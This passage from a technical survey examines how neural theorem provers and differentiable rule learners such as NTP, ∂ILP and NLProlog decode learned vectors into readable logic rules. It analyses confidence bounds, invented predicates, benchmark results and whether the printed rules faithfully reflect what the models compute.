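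Rocktäschel and Riedel state that no proof using the rule can score higher than γ. In such a proof, the head vector must match the goal's predicate, and each body vector must match the predicate of some fact. These predicates are all known, so each match scores at most the vector's similarity to its nearest name. The proof's score is the minimum over all its matches, so it cannot exceed the smallest of these similarities, which is γ. A proof attains this bound if the facts use exactly the printed predicates and the constants match exactly.

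This argument assumes that facts satisfy the conditions. In a deeper proof, another learned rule could satisfy one of them, and the bound can then fail. Suppose training produces two rules that share a vector v far from every known predicate:

```
grandpaOf(x, y) ← v(x, y)
v(x, y) ← grandfatherOf(x, y)
```

Both have a low confidence, say 0.1, because no named predicate is close to v. But v matches itself perfectly, so the chain proves grandpaOf(abe, bart) from grandfatherOf(abe, bart) with a score of 1. The depth limit of 2 rules out such chains in the published experiments.

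The confidence measures how well the names fit the vectors, not the probability that the rule is true or how often the prover uses it. A rule with a confidence of 0.99 could be false, or it might never provide the best proof of anything.

### When two names are almost equally close

A high confidence doesn't rule out a second name that fits nearly as well. Suppose that the NTP has learned

```
locatedIn(x, y) ← v(x, z) ∧ locatedIn(z, y)
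```

with exact vectors for locatedIn. Put v at (0, 0), neighborOf at (0.30, 0) and tradesWith at (0, 0.32). The similarity of v is e^−0.30 = 0.74 to neighborOf and e^−0.32 = 0.73 to tradesWith. The program prints neighborOf, with a confidence of 0.74.

The prover now has four facts: Portugal neighbours Spain, Spain is in Europe, Brazil trades with China, and China is in Asia. We assume that the vectors of different places are far enough apart that swapping one place for another never gives a better proof.

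| Version of the rule | Portugal is in Europe | Brazil is in Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector v, matched by similarity | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| v replaced by neighborOf, matched by similarity | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Printed rule, read as Datalog | derived | not derived |

The trained prover scores the two conclusions almost equally. Any prediction threshold below 0.73 would accept both, although a reader of the printed rule would expect only the first.

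The middle row separates two causes of the difference. Rounding v to the nearest name moves the rule away from tradesWith, which lowers Brazil's score from 0.73 to 0.64. The remaining 0.64 comes from the similarity between neighborOf and tradesWith, so even a rule that decodes perfectly would apply to trading partners to some extent. Printing the runner-up and its similarity would expose the first problem. Exposing the second requires a list of the known predicates that the prover treats as similar.

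### Benchmark results and printed rules

Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the NTP on four small databases. One of them, Countries, has 1,158 facts about 244 countries, 23 subregions and 5 regions, and the task is to find the region of 20 test countries. It has three versions, each with more facts removed. In S1, the prover can go through the subregion. For example, Portugal is in Southern Europe, which is in Europe. S2 removes the subregions of the test countries, so the prover has to go through a neighbour. S3 also removes the regions of those neighbours in the training set, so the prover may have to go through a neighbour's neighbour.

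The other three are Kinship (relations in an Aboriginal Australian community), Nations (relations between countries) and UMLS (medical concepts). Their score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The program ranks each true test fact against false versions of it, and the MRR is the average of 1/rank over these facts. An MRR of 1 means every true fact ranked first.

The published scores for the plain NTP were too high. Minervini, Bošnjak, Rocktäschel, Riedel and colleagues traced the error to a faulty evaluation function and recalculated the scores in *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (2019).

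| Dataset | ComplEx, 2017 | NTP, 2017 | NTPλ, 2017 | NTP, corrected 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The corrected table leaves out NTPλ and ComplEx, so it doesn't show whether NTPλ beat ComplEx on UMLS. The Countries scores did not change. On S3, the plain NTP averaged 56.7 out of 100 over ten runs, against 48.4 for ComplEx, but the NTP's scores had a standard deviation of 17.6, so its results depended heavily on the random start. NTPλ beat ComplEx significantly on all three versions of Countries.

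The rules printed for NTPλ include these:

| Dataset | Printed rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Countries S1 | locatedIn(x, y) ← locatedIn(x, z) ∧ locatedIn(z, y) | 0.90 |
| Countries S2 | locatedIn(x, y) ← neighborOf(x, z) ∧ locatedIn(z, y) | 0.63 |
| Countries S3 | locatedIn(x, y) ← neighborOf(x, z) ∧ neighborOf(z, w) ∧ locatedIn(w, y) | 0.32 |
| UMLS | isa(x, y) ← isa(x, z) ∧ isa(z, y) | 0.77 |
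| Nations | expeldiplomats(x, y) ← negativebehavior(x, y) | 0.46 |
| Kinship | term15(x, y) ← term5(y, x) | 0.98 |

The three Countries rules are the ones the tasks were designed to require, which is good evidence that the NTP can learn rules. Their confidences are harder to interpret. A confidence of 0.90 means that the worst-fitting vector is at a distance of 0.11 from its name. For confidences of 0.63 and 0.32, the distances are 0.46 and 1.14. The S3 rule can therefore never give a fact a score above 0.32, and it affects the result only if no other proof scores higher. If two countries have vectors with a similarity of 0.4, copying the region from one to the other gives a higher score than the rule can.

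The Kinship rule has the highest confidence but is the hardest to read, because the dataset's relation names are anonymized. The Nations rule, which comes from Rocktäschel's thesis, is easy to read but much too strong, because it implies that any country behaving badly towards another expels the other's diplomats. Both papers print only a few examples per dataset. With three templates and 20 copies of each, every model for Nations, Kinship or UMLS contains 60 learned rules, and readers can't tell from the printed ones how sensible the others are.

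### Faster searches with the same decoding

Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues also built a faster version, the Greedy NTP. Instead of scoring every fact and trying every rule, it looks up only the facts nearest to the goal and tries only the rules whose heads are nearest to it. This made larger databases feasible, including one with 91,638 facts.

The Greedy NTP still prints the name of the nearest known predicate. An optional change makes each blank a weighted average of the known predicates' vectors, with trainable weights. The printed name can still be misleading, because the average can land next to a predicate that contributes almost nothing to it. For example, if three predicates lie on a line at −1, 0.1 and 1, the equal average of the outer two is at 0, and the program prints the name of the middle one.

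One of the printed rules for Countries is

```
neighborOf(x, y) ← neighborOf(x, z) ∧ locatedIn(z, y)
```

France neighbours Spain and Spain is in Europe, so France neighbours Europe by this rule. The head should be locatedIn, as in the rule from 2017. If this is not a misprint, the learned head vector ended up closer to neighborOf than to locatedIn, but was still similar enough to locatedIn for the prover to use the rule on questions about locatedIn. The predictions could then be good even though the printed rule is absurd.

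In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed list of rules with a network that generates rules for each goal. Their Conditional Theorem Prover (CTP) computes the vectors of a suitable rule from the vector of the goal's predicate. In the simplest version, each new vector is a linear function of the goal predicate's vector, f(x) = Wx + b. On the Nations dataset, the CTP generated two rules per goal, whereas the NTP had to go through 60.

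They tested the CTP on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. After training on chains of two to four family links, it had to solve chains of up to ten, and it kept its accuracy on long chains better than most of the other networks. The Greedy NTP did not fit even the training data as well. The team suspected this was because it tries only the nearest rules, which gives the other rules no chance to improve.

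The printed CTP rules also use the nearest names, and those for CLUTRR are sensible, such as "the child of a child is a grandchild". But the team concedes that rules that a black-box network generates can be difficult to inspect, and offers a version that stores a fixed set of rules in a memory and blends them to suit the goal. Without the memory, one can print the rule for each known predicate, but the prover may also use rules that weren't printed. When it proves a condition by applying another rule, it feeds the condition's learned vector back into the network. That vector may lie between the vectors of two names, and the resulting rule need not resemble the one printed for either.

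### Planting rules to see whether the prover finds them

Real databases rarely come with a list of the rules that hold in them. In *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, de Jong and Sha (2019) generated data from rules they had chosen, so they knew exactly which rules the NTP should print.

Each dataset had five predicates and one planted rule, such as P0(x) ← P1(x) ∧ P2(x). One-place predicates held at random for half of the constants, and two-place predicates for a quarter of the pairs. The head of the planted rule held wherever its body did. The NTP got three copies of the correct template, so it only had to fill in the predicates.

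De Jong and Sha then decoded the learned rules in the usual way and measured *recall*, the share of planted rules that appeared among the decoded ones, averaged over 50 runs. They measured prediction quality with ROC-AUC, the probability that a true test fact scores higher than a false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

| Planted rule | Recall | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
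| One condition, one-place predicates | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| One condition, two-place predicates | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Two conditions, one-place predicates | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Two conditions, two-place predicates | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Three conditions, one-place predicates | 0.02 | 0.81 |

A recall of 0.04 means that the planted rule appeared in two of 50 runs. Printing random rules would do about as well. A rule with two conditions has three blanks with five candidates each, so it has 125 possible readings, two of which are correct because the order of the conditions doesn't matter. Three random rules would therefore include a correct one in about 5% of runs.

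The predictions were nevertheless much better than chance. De Jong and Sha suggest that the NTP places related predicates close together and matches them directly, and we can calculate how well this should work. Suppose the prover learns only that P0 resembles P1. Every test fact P0(a) comes from a case in which the planted rule's body holds, so P1(a) is true and P0(a) gets a high score. But a third of the constants for which P0 is false also satisfy P1 and score equally high. A true fact therefore scores higher than a false one in two-thirds of comparisons and ties in the rest, which gives a ROC-AUC of 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83. For two-place predicates, only a fifth of the false cases satisfy P1, and the result is 0.90. The measured values were 0.81 and 0.89.

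The NTP could therefore have reached these scores just by treating two predicates as near-synonyms. It probably learned a simpler, false rule, P0(x) ← P1(x), and stored it as a distance between vectors rather than as a rule the program could print. A researcher who looked only at ROC-AUC might conclude that it had roughly learned the planted rule.

### Why the rule goes unused

This happens because the scoring formula takes the maximum over all proofs of a fact, so training improves only the best proof. The score of that proof depends only on its worst match, so a training step moves just two vectors.

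De Jong and Sha explain this with a rule that anyone with a brother has a sibling. The template is B(x) ← A(x), and the prover has to derive HasSibling(emily) from HasBrother(emily). It can match the two facts directly or apply the rule, which requires HasSibling to match B and HasBrother to match A. Suppose that the random vectors give these similarities:

- HasSibling and HasBrother: 0.30
- HasSibling and B: 0.25
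- HasBrother and A: 0.40

The direct proof scores 0.30 and the rule scores 0.25, so training moves HasSibling and HasBrother closer together and leaves A and B where they are. The direct proof's lead is likely to be larger on the next example. If B had started slightly closer to HasSibling, the rule might have scored higher and kept improving instead.

Longer rules start at a greater disadvantage. The score of a rule with two conditions is the lowest of three random matches, while a direct proof needs only one good match between predicates. Made-up facts can lower the score of a misleading direct match, but not often enough. In the data with two conditions and one-place predicates, P1 holds for 60% of the constants that have P0 and for 33% of those that don't, so matching P0 with P1 helps more often than it hurts.

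Several experiments support this explanation. In the simplest setting, the correlation between the score of the best rule and the score of the direct match was −0.85 at the end of training. Runs ended with one or the other, seldom with both. De Jong and Sha also moved the best-placed rule closer to the planted one before training. Halving the distance raised recall for two-condition rules from 0 to 0.90, whereas using 50 copies of the template instead of 3 raised it only to 0.06.

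The remedy is to train more than one proof of each fact. One method trains the second-best proof as well as the best. Another sorts the proofs by type, such as a direct match or a match through a rule, and trains the best proof of each type, so a direct match no longer keeps the rule from being trained. For two-condition rules, each method alone gave a recall of 0.16 or less. Combining them raised recall to 0.92 for both one-place and two-place predicates, and ROC-AUC to 0.96 and 0.98 respectively. Matching P0 with P1 alone should give a ROC-AUC of only about 0.83 and 0.90, so the prover was presumably now using the rules.

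The improved version still had trouble with harder data. Recall was at most 0.64 for rules with three conditions. It fell to 0.47 when the data contained two planted rules instead of one, and to 0.34 when the head followed from the body only 70% of the time.

Cornelio and Thost (2019), who present another test data generator in *RuDaS*, criticise de Jong and Sha's datasets as small and limited to five simple templates. This hardly weakens the negative result, because a prover that misses simple rules in small datasets is unlikely to find complicated rules in large ones. It does make the recall of 0.92 less reassuring. The RuDaS datasets leave out 20% to 40% of the facts that follow from the rules and contain rules that depend on one another.

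The failures do not contradict the rules printed for Countries, because those came from NTPλ, which adds ComplEx to the training, while de Jong and Sha trained the prover alone. But their result shows that good predictions are no evidence for the printed rules, so the rules need a separate check.

### Rule recovery in newer systems

*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) reports a similar test on a different kind of system, a network that reads a table of true-or-false features and outputs a formula. The formula is typically a set of alternatives joined by "or", each a list of conditions joined by "and". With one alternative and one condition, the output was logically equivalent to the planted formula in 99.5% of cases. With four alternatives of three conditions each, this fell to 24.0%. Predictions remained 85% to 100% accurate throughout, so the gap that de Jong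 and Sha found also occurs outside the NTP.

The number of alternatives mattered more than their length. Four alternatives with a single condition each gave 34.2%, compared with 81.7% for one alternative with three conditions. This test is also more lenient than comparing printed names, because it counts a differently worded formula as correct if it means the same thing.

*What Comes Next and Why* (2026) describes a network that predicts events from earlier ones. Each test dataset contained 20 planted rules. The printed rules corresponded closely to planted ones, but the program missed some rules and often shortened long ones. A shortened rule has fewer conditions, so it applies in more cases than it should. The NTP's P0(x) ← P1(x) is also too broad, but that mistake is hidden in its vectors, while this one is visible in the printed rule.

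Noise causes further losses. *ANDRE* recovered 9 of 14 planted rules across several noisy datasets. An earlier learner, DFORL, broke down under moderate noise, which the paper attributes to DFORL multiplying scores.

*When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) applies a related test to large language models that reason in steps. The models receive the rules along with the question and have to list the ones they used. The rules they listed were often right, but they left many out, especially when the problem contained a lot of irrelevant material. A correct answer with the wrong rules suggests that the model took a shortcut, as the NTP does with direct matches.

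### Is decoding a form of extraction?

Rocktäschel and Riedel write that the NTP learns "latent rules that we can decode to human-readable symbolic rules". Tena Cucala and colleagues list the same prover among the methods that "do not provide a way to extract rules from the model" and call its predictions a black box. Rocktäschel and Riedel's standard is met if every learned rule has a readable counterpart, but Tena Cucala and colleagues want a set of rules that accounts for the predictions, and they regard soundness as the minimum.

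The confidence bound helps show how far decoding meets that standard. Suppose a model asserts every fact that scores at least 0.5, and one of its printed rules has a confidence of 0.63. Wherever the rule's conditions hold exactly as printed, the prover has a proof of the conclusion that scores 0.63. The prover uses the best proof's score, so the conclusion scores at least 0.63. The model therefore asserts everything that one application of the rule derives, on any dataset. In this sense, a printed rule is sound if its confidence is at or above the prediction threshold and the prover searches all proofs, without dropping any to save time.

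This guarantee does not hold for rules whose confidence is below the prediction threshold. The S3 rule for Countries has a confidence of 0.32, so with a threshold of 0.5 it could never produce a prediction, but a reader who applied it would derive many facts. The papers print such rules alongside the others.

The larger problem is that decoding is incomplete. It covers only the learned rules and leaves out direct matches between known predicates, swaps between similar constants, and every name for a blank except the nearest. In de Jong and Sha's failed runs, direct matches between known predicates probably accounted for most of the correct predictions. The black-box description is fair for those runs, because a reader with the complete printout of the rules would still not know why the model predicted a given fact.

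A complete printout is still possible. With the threshold at 0.5, a proof succeeds exactly when all of its matches score at least 0.5, because its score is their minimum. A fact succeeds exactly when at least one of its proofs does. It therefore only matters which pairs of names reach 0.5, and ordinary rules can express that. The printout would contain each learned rule once for every combination of names within the threshold, a rule such as grandpaOf(x, y) ← grandfatherOf(x, y) for every pair of similar predicates, and a list of which constants can replace each other. For a fixed set of names and a full search, this program would be faithful to the NTP.

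A printout of every combination of names within the threshold would also be long. With ten such names for each of three blanks, one learned rule would become 1,000 printed rules, and the nearest-name printout is short because it includes only one of them.

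## Reasoners that invent predicates with no name

Nearest-name decoding fails when a rule needs a predicate that the data don't name. Take the even numbers, with facts about only two predicates: zero(0), and succ(0, 1), succ(1, 2) and so on, where succ(x, y) means that y comes directly after x. With at most two conditions per rule, a program cannot define "even" without inventing a further predicate, such as "two steps on". If a network learns a vector for "two steps on" and the decoder can only choose among the known predicates, it will print succ, the only one with two arguments:

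```
even(x) ← even(y) ∧ succ(y, x)
```

Since 0 is even, this rule makes 1 even, then 2, and then every number. The network itself might have classified every number correctly.

### Forward chaining with spare predicates

In *Logical Rule Induction and Theory Learning Using Neural Theorem Proving*, Campero, Pareja and colleagues (2018) use a vector for each known predicate and for each of a fixed number of auxiliary predicates, which start with no meaning. The designer supplies rule templates, as for the NTP, but inference runs forwards from the facts. Each fact has a predicate vector, its constants and a confidence between 0 and 1, which starts at 1 for known facts.

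In each round, the program tries every rule on every pair of facts. The constants have to fit the rule exactly, so this network cannot swap one person for another as the NTP can. If they fit, the program creates one new fact for every predicate p in the vocabulary, because the head of the rule is also just a vector and could stand for any of them. The value of the new fact is

```
v_new = cos(h, p) · cos(b₁, f₁) · cos(b₂, f₂) · v₁ · v₂
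```

where h, b₁ and b₂ are the vectors of the rule's head and two conditions, f₁ and f₂ are the predicate vectors of the two facts, and v₁ and v₂ are the values of those facts. If the network already has the new fact, it keeps the higher value. After a set number of rounds, the training program compares the results with the correct answers and adjusts the vectors.

For the even numbers, Campero and colleagues used one auxiliary predicate, here called aux, and obtained this program:

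```
even(x) ← zero(x)
aux(x, y) ← succ(x, z) ∧ succ(z, y)
even(x) ← even(y) ∧ aux(y, x)
```

The data don't determine where the vector of aux should lie. The formula only requires it to point the same way as the head of the second rule and the last condition of the third, and away from the other predicates. The meaning of aux therefore comes entirely from the rules and can't be inferred from how far its vector is from that of succ.

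Multiplying so many numbers keeps the values low, as Glanois, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Rule Induction*. If every cosine is 0.95, deriving that 2 is even involves eight of them, which gives a value of 0.66. Each further even number adds six more cosines, so the value for 10 is only 0.19.

This makes the printed names more reliable. Campero and colleagues count a run as successful only if its mean squared error is below 0.0001. If all the cosines are equal, they must be at least 0.9993 to meet that standard on the numbers from 0 to 10, which puts every vector within about 2° of its symbol. With Rocktäschel's minimum, a long proof would score no worse than its worst match, so training would have less reason to make the matches exact.

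### Choosing among written-out rules

∂ILP, the system that Evans and Grefenstette (2017) present in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, doesn't use vectors for predicates at all. The designer specifies how many invented predicates there are and how many arguments each one takes. The program then writes out every rule of the permitted form. For aux, the candidates include the correct definition and many useless ones, such as

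```
aux(x, y) ← succ(x, z) ∧ succ(y, z)
```

∂ILP allows up to two rules per predicate, so it gives a trainable weight to every pair of candidate rules and turns the weights into probabilities with a softmax. In each round of inference, it applies all the pairs and averages their results, weighted by probability. An invented predicate is therefore an ordinary symbol from the start, and training only chooses its definition.

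After training, ∂ILP prints every rule with a probability above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette describe as arbitrary. On data without errors, all the probability ends up on one pair of rules per predicate unless training gets stuck. The printed program is then the one the network runs, and the threshold doesn't matter.

If the probability stays spread out, the printout can omit rules that affect the predictions. ∂ILP combines a fact's old value a with a newly derived value b as a + b − ab, so the value rises each time the program derives the fact again. A rule with a probability of 0.05 is too weak to print, but if its conditions are known facts, its conclusion has a value of at least 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n rounds, which exceeds 0.5 from the fourteenth round on.

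### Working out what a symbol means

∂ILP finds the same three rules for the even numbers as Campero and colleagues. A reader can work out what aux means by substituting numbers for x. With x = 0, the first condition gives z = 1 and the second gives y = 2, so aux(0, 2) holds. With x = 1, the same steps give aux(1, 3). In general, aux(x, y) holds when y is x + 2.

The reader can also eliminate the symbol by replacing it with its definition, which logic programmers call unfolding:

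```
even(x) ← even(y) ∧ succ(y, z) ∧ succ(z, x)
```

Every predicate in this rule has a known meaning, so the reader can check it without deciding what to call aux.

A printed definition can even correct its authors. For the numbers divisible by three, which players of the children's game Fizz-Buzz replace with "fizz", ∂ILP invented two predicates:

```
fizz(x) ← zero(x)
fizz(x) ← fizz(y) ∧ pred1(y, x)
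pred1(x, y) ← succ(x, z) ∧ pred2(z, y)
pred2(x, y) ← succ(x, z) ∧ succ(z, y)
```

The rules for pred1(x, y) make y three greater than x, since putting in x = 0 gives pred1(0, 3). Evans and Grefenstette explain the predicate the other way round, as x being three greater than y, but they use the right direction later, when they reuse it to learn the multiples of five.

Unfolding doesn't work for recursive definitions. To find the nodes of a graph that lie on a cycle, ∂ILP learned this program:

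```
cyclic(x) ← pred(x, x)
pred(x, y) ← edge(x, y)
pred(x, y) ← pred(x, z) ∧ pred(z, y)
```

Replacing pred with its definition brings in pred again, so the substitution never ends. The reader has to recognise that pred(x, y) means "one can get from x to y along the edges", which is easy here but takes insight.

Some invented predicates have a clear definition but no everyday name. In one task, ∂ILP had to decide whether the number in the left-hand picture was smaller than the number in the right-hand one. In some runs it invented the less-than relation, but in another it invented a predicate that holds for the pairs (n + 1, n) where n is at least the left-hand number. If the left-hand picture shows 2, these pairs are (3, 2), (4, 3), (5, 4) and so on, and the program checks whether the right-hand number comes first in one of them. Evans and Grefenstette call this a "ladder". Both programs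 give the right answers, so the task alone does not determine which concept ∂ILP invents.

Glanois and colleagues' changes to Campero's design make definitions easier to follow. They assign each invented predicate to a single template, so it is clear which rule defines it. They also arrange the predicates in layers. In the version without recursion, a predicate can use only those in lower layers, so unfolding always ends with known predicates. The unfolded definition can still be long. If every definition has two conditions, a predicate in the fourth layer can unfold into 16 conditions.

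### How often the systems find a solution

Campero and colleagues tested their network on 18 of the 20 tasks that Evans and Grefenstette had used. The scores are the percentage of random starts that led to a correct solution. Both systems scored 100% on ten tasks, and these are the other eight:

| Task | ∂ILP | Campero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers, using "two steps on" | 48.5 | 100 |
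| Multiples of three | 10 | 10 |
| Multiples of five | 14 | 70 |
| Length of a list | 92.5 | 100 |
| Grandparent | 96.5 | 100 |
| Node next to a red node | 50.5 | 100 |
| Node with at least two children | 95 | 0 |
| Node next to one of the same colour | 94.5 | 0 |

On the multiples-of-five task, Campero and colleagues list ∂ILP at 35%, but Evans and Grefenstette report that number for a variant that computes "and" by taking the minimum. The main version scored 14%.

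The comparison somewhat favours Campero and colleagues, whose templates fix the position of every variable. For the even numbers, their three templates have the same shape as the three rules in the solution. ∂ILP's templates specify only how many extra variables a rule may have and whether it may use invented predicates. Campero and colleagues suspect that the two complete failures occurred because training reaches the correct solution only if the random vectors start very close to it.

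A low success rate doesn't make the successful programs less readable. Evans and Grefenstette recommend running ∂ILP many times, perhaps 100, and keeping the program with the lowest training error.

### Inventing facts as well as rules

Campero and colleagues also had their network learn a small set of *core facts* from which rules could derive everything it had observed. If salmon, trout and cod are fish and fish have four properties, a full list contains 19 facts: three about what is a fish, four about fish in general and twelve about the three species. Seven core facts are enough, together with this rule:

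```
has(x, y) ← is(x, z) ∧ has(z, y)
```

The network gives every possible core fact a trainable value that starts at 0.5. The loss measures how badly the derived facts reproduce the observations and adds a penalty for the total value of the core facts. The network can therefore lower its loss by dropping any core fact that the rules can derive from the others.

One test used 145 facts about plants and animals, which a perfect solution would reduce to 40. The network kept 69 core facts on average. It learned the right rules in 70% of runs and recovered the facts with 99% accuracy.

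The other test had 30 facts about a family of ten, using words such as mother, son and husband. The network had to invent four predicates that a reader would call female, male, spouse and child, and use them in rules such as this one:

```
mother(x, y) ← female(x) ∧ child(y, x)
```

It found the rules in every run and recovered the facts with 96% accuracy. But it kept 30.8 core facts on average, so it didn't compress the data at all. The best solution has 28. (The paper's versions of the wife and husband rules contain "child" where they should have "spouse". As printed, they would make every daughter her parent's wife.)

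These four predicates have no defining rules. The reader has to identify "female" from the list of people it applies to and from its role in the rule for mothers. This is manageable with ten people, but the list doesn't determine whether the predicate applies to an eleventh. The rule for "two steps on", by contrast, applies to any number.

### Asking a language model for a name

An invented predicate's definition is enough to check a rule that uses it, but a name helps people read the rule. In experiments, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues found that both anonymous predicate symbols and the complexity of a logic program affected how well people understood it.

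In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) removed predicate names from sets of rules and asked seven language models, most from 2024, to suggest new ones. The better models did well when the rules included definitions of the unnamed predicates. For a set of family relations, three models named every predicate correctly.

They also tried rules that used a missing predicate without defining it:

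```
grandparent(x, y) ← h0(x, z) ∧ h0(z, y)
```

Six of the seven models suggested "parent". In a rule about cousins, only four identified the missing predicate as "siblings". One of the three that failed had named the same relation correctly when it could see the definition.

A reader guesses that h0 means "parent" because they know what a grandparent is. If the network had learned a slightly different relation for h0, such as "parent or guardian", the printed rule would look the same and the reader would still guess "parent". A name inferred only from how a predicate is used therefore describes what the network should have learned, which may differ from what it did learn.

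Even with a definition, a suggested name can mislead. Gentili and colleagues had a rule learner invent a predicate for a single two-way or one-way road between two places. Two models suggested the name "is_connected", which Gentili and colleagues accept as plausible. But many readers would take this to include places several roads apart, which the program already covers with another predicate, "reachable". For a set of chemical structure rules containing 24 unnamed predicates, Gentili and colleagues could not tell whether the suggested names were meaningful and concluded that an expert would have to decide.

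### When there is no definition to check

A reader can check an invented predicate if the program prints all the rules that define it and they are short enough to follow. This check fails if a learned vector isn't close to any one symbol's vector. Suppose the vector for the last condition of the even-number rule ends up halfway between those for aux and succ, which are at right angles, so that its cosine to each is 0.71. The printed definition of aux is still correct, but the printout doesn't define the vector the network uses, which also lets the rule apply to numbers one step apart.

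Other systems use a small neural network to compute an invented predicate from raw measurements. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) notes that such predicates are not inherently interpretable. A reader may learn almost nothing from a rule that uses one, even if the rule is short.

They propose learning a cutoff instead. For a measurement x and a learned cutoff t, their predicate has the value tanh((x − t)/T), which lies between −1 for false and 1 for true, and the program prints it as "x > t". T falls during training, which brings the values closer to −1 or 1. The printed condition is either true or false, but near the cutoff the network uses a value in between. If x exceeds t by 0.05 and T is 0.1, for example, the value is only 0.46. Baugh and colleagues' method for translating the rules assumes values of exactly −1 or 1, so the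 translated rules may not match the network.

Example images can also take the place of a definition. In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) trained a system on pictures of coloured shapes. It sorts the shapes into groups and learns rules such as positive ← p1(V, R), where V and R are two of the groups. Language models then take sample shapes from each group as input and name the relation between them.

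In one task, a picture was positive if it contained two pairs of matching shapes, one pair in the same colour and the other in different colours. The language models named one placeholder "same shape (triangle) with different colors" and another the same for circles. Merging the two produced this rule:

```
positive ← same_shape_and_different_color(X, Y)
```

The rule is easy to read but too broad, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because it does not require the pair in the same colour. A picture with a red triangle, a blue triangle, a yellow square and a red circle satisfies the rule but is not a positive example.

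The name also doesn't quite match what the network computes. In the network, p1 is true whenever a picture contains a shape from each of the two groups, and it doesn't compare their shapes or colours. The merged rule also covers squares, which neither original placeholder covered. All three language models that Gao and colleagues used gave the placeholders the same meanings, but the models had seen only the sample shapes, so their agreement doesn't show that the name fits the network.

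## Approximate matching in NLProlog, DeepSoftLog and Tensor Logic

*NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) describes a question-answering system whose predicates are taken from sentences. These predicates need no invented names, because readers can tell roughly what they mean from their wording. The system depends heavily on approximate matching because people can word the same relation in many ways.

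### Sentences as predicates

NLProlog finds the names in a text and pairs up those that occur in the same sentence. The sentence, with the two names blanked out, becomes the predicate. "Socrates was born in Athens and his father was Sophronicus" yields three facts, including this one:

```
[ENT1 was born in ENT2 and his father was Sophronicus](Socrates, Athens)
```

A pretrained encoder turns each predicate into a vector, and a small trainable network then adjusts the vector. Predicates in questions and rules get a separate network, because "parent" in a question could mean either "is the parent of" or "has the parent". The match score is the cosine similarity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

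```
s = (1 + cosine) / 2
```

The prover works backwards, like Prolog. Suppose a learned rule has the form p₁(x, z) ← p₂(x, y) ∧ p₃(y, z), where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are blanks, and someone asks in which country Socrates was born. The prover matches the question with p₁, "was born in" with p₂ and "belongs to" with p₃. If the cosines are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the match scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Weber and colleagues allow either the minimum or the product as the score of a proof, which gives 0.7 or 0.504 here, and they don't specify which their experiments used. An answer gets the score of its highest-scoring proof.

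### A cutoff chosen by the user

Cetoli trains a threshold for each condition, but NLProlog has a single cutoff λ that the user sets for all matches. Weber and colleagues set it to 0.5. The prover rejects any match below λ and abandons a proof once its running score falls below λ. When match scores are multiplied, the proof above barely passes the cutoff. If its worst match had a cosine of 0.3 instead of 0.4, its score would be 0.468 and the prover would drop it.

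The cutoff also rises during the search. Once the prover has found a proof that scores 0.7, it drops every partial proof that scores less. A proof's score cannot rise as the proof grows, so this never discards the best proof. Weber and colleagues found this pruning crucial for searching their datasets. The Greedy NTP also treats text as predicates, but Minervini and colleagues limit its search to the nearest facts, however poor the match, instead of setting a minimum similarity.

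On NLProlog's scale, a cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0, so two random vectors pass about half the time. Cetoli's lowest threshold, a cosine of 0.6, would be 0.8 on the same scale.

### Where the right answers came from

Weber and colleagues tested NLProlog on questions that often require combining information from several documents. The MedHop questions are about which drugs interact, and each of the other four sets, taken from WikiHop, covers one relation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the development data. The baselines are several versions of two neural question-answering models, BiDAF and FastQA.

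| Dataset | Best baseline | NLProlog | Without rules | Without the network for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHop | 52.63 | 65.78 | 64.33 | 37.13 |
| Publisher | 75.93 | 83.33 | 83.33 | 68.52 |
| Developer | 68.97 | 68.97 | 68.97 | 41.38 |
| Country | 66.49 | 77.84 | 74.23 | 72.16 |
| Record label | 78.09 | 79.51 | 74.91 | 64.66 |

Some of these leads are small. NLProlog beat the best baseline by four questions out of 54 on publishers and four out of 283 on record labels. On MedHop's hidden test set it scored only 29.3%, 18.5 points below BiDAF, and Weber and colleagues could not find out why.

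Removing the rules made no difference on two datasets and lowered scores by less than five points on the others. Removing the network that adjusts the vectors of names lowered scores far more on all but one dataset. In one proof, NLProlog placed a concert hall in Russia by treating the hall as similar to Saint Petersburg. The team suspects that much of the reasoning consists of substituting one name for another in this way. They also examined 55 questions that NLProlog got wrong and a baseline got right. In 49% of them, NLProlog had matched the wrong names, often by predicting a record label from the artist's own country.

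A list of rules would therefore explain few of these answers, and the paper doesn't print one. It prints proof trees, which show the phrases and names that the prover matched in a particular proof. A tree shows the swap between the concert hall and the city, which nearest-name decoding would hide. But each tree explains only one answer and doesn't show what else the same rule would match. Decoding the blanks would also be awkward, since the nearest known predicate might be a whole sentence about Sophronicus.

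### Four requirements for a matching function

Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, ask what a matching function should guarantee. They set four requirements:

- *Well-defined*: two logically equivalent programs give every question the same score.
- *Non-redundant*: replacing a direct match by a detour through a third symbol never raises a proof's score.
- *Connected*: between any two different symbols there is room for a third that is closer to both. Grey can match white and black at 0.5 each while white and black match at only 0.25.
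- *Effectively optimizable*: the score is differentiable, and training can adjust every proof, not just the best one.

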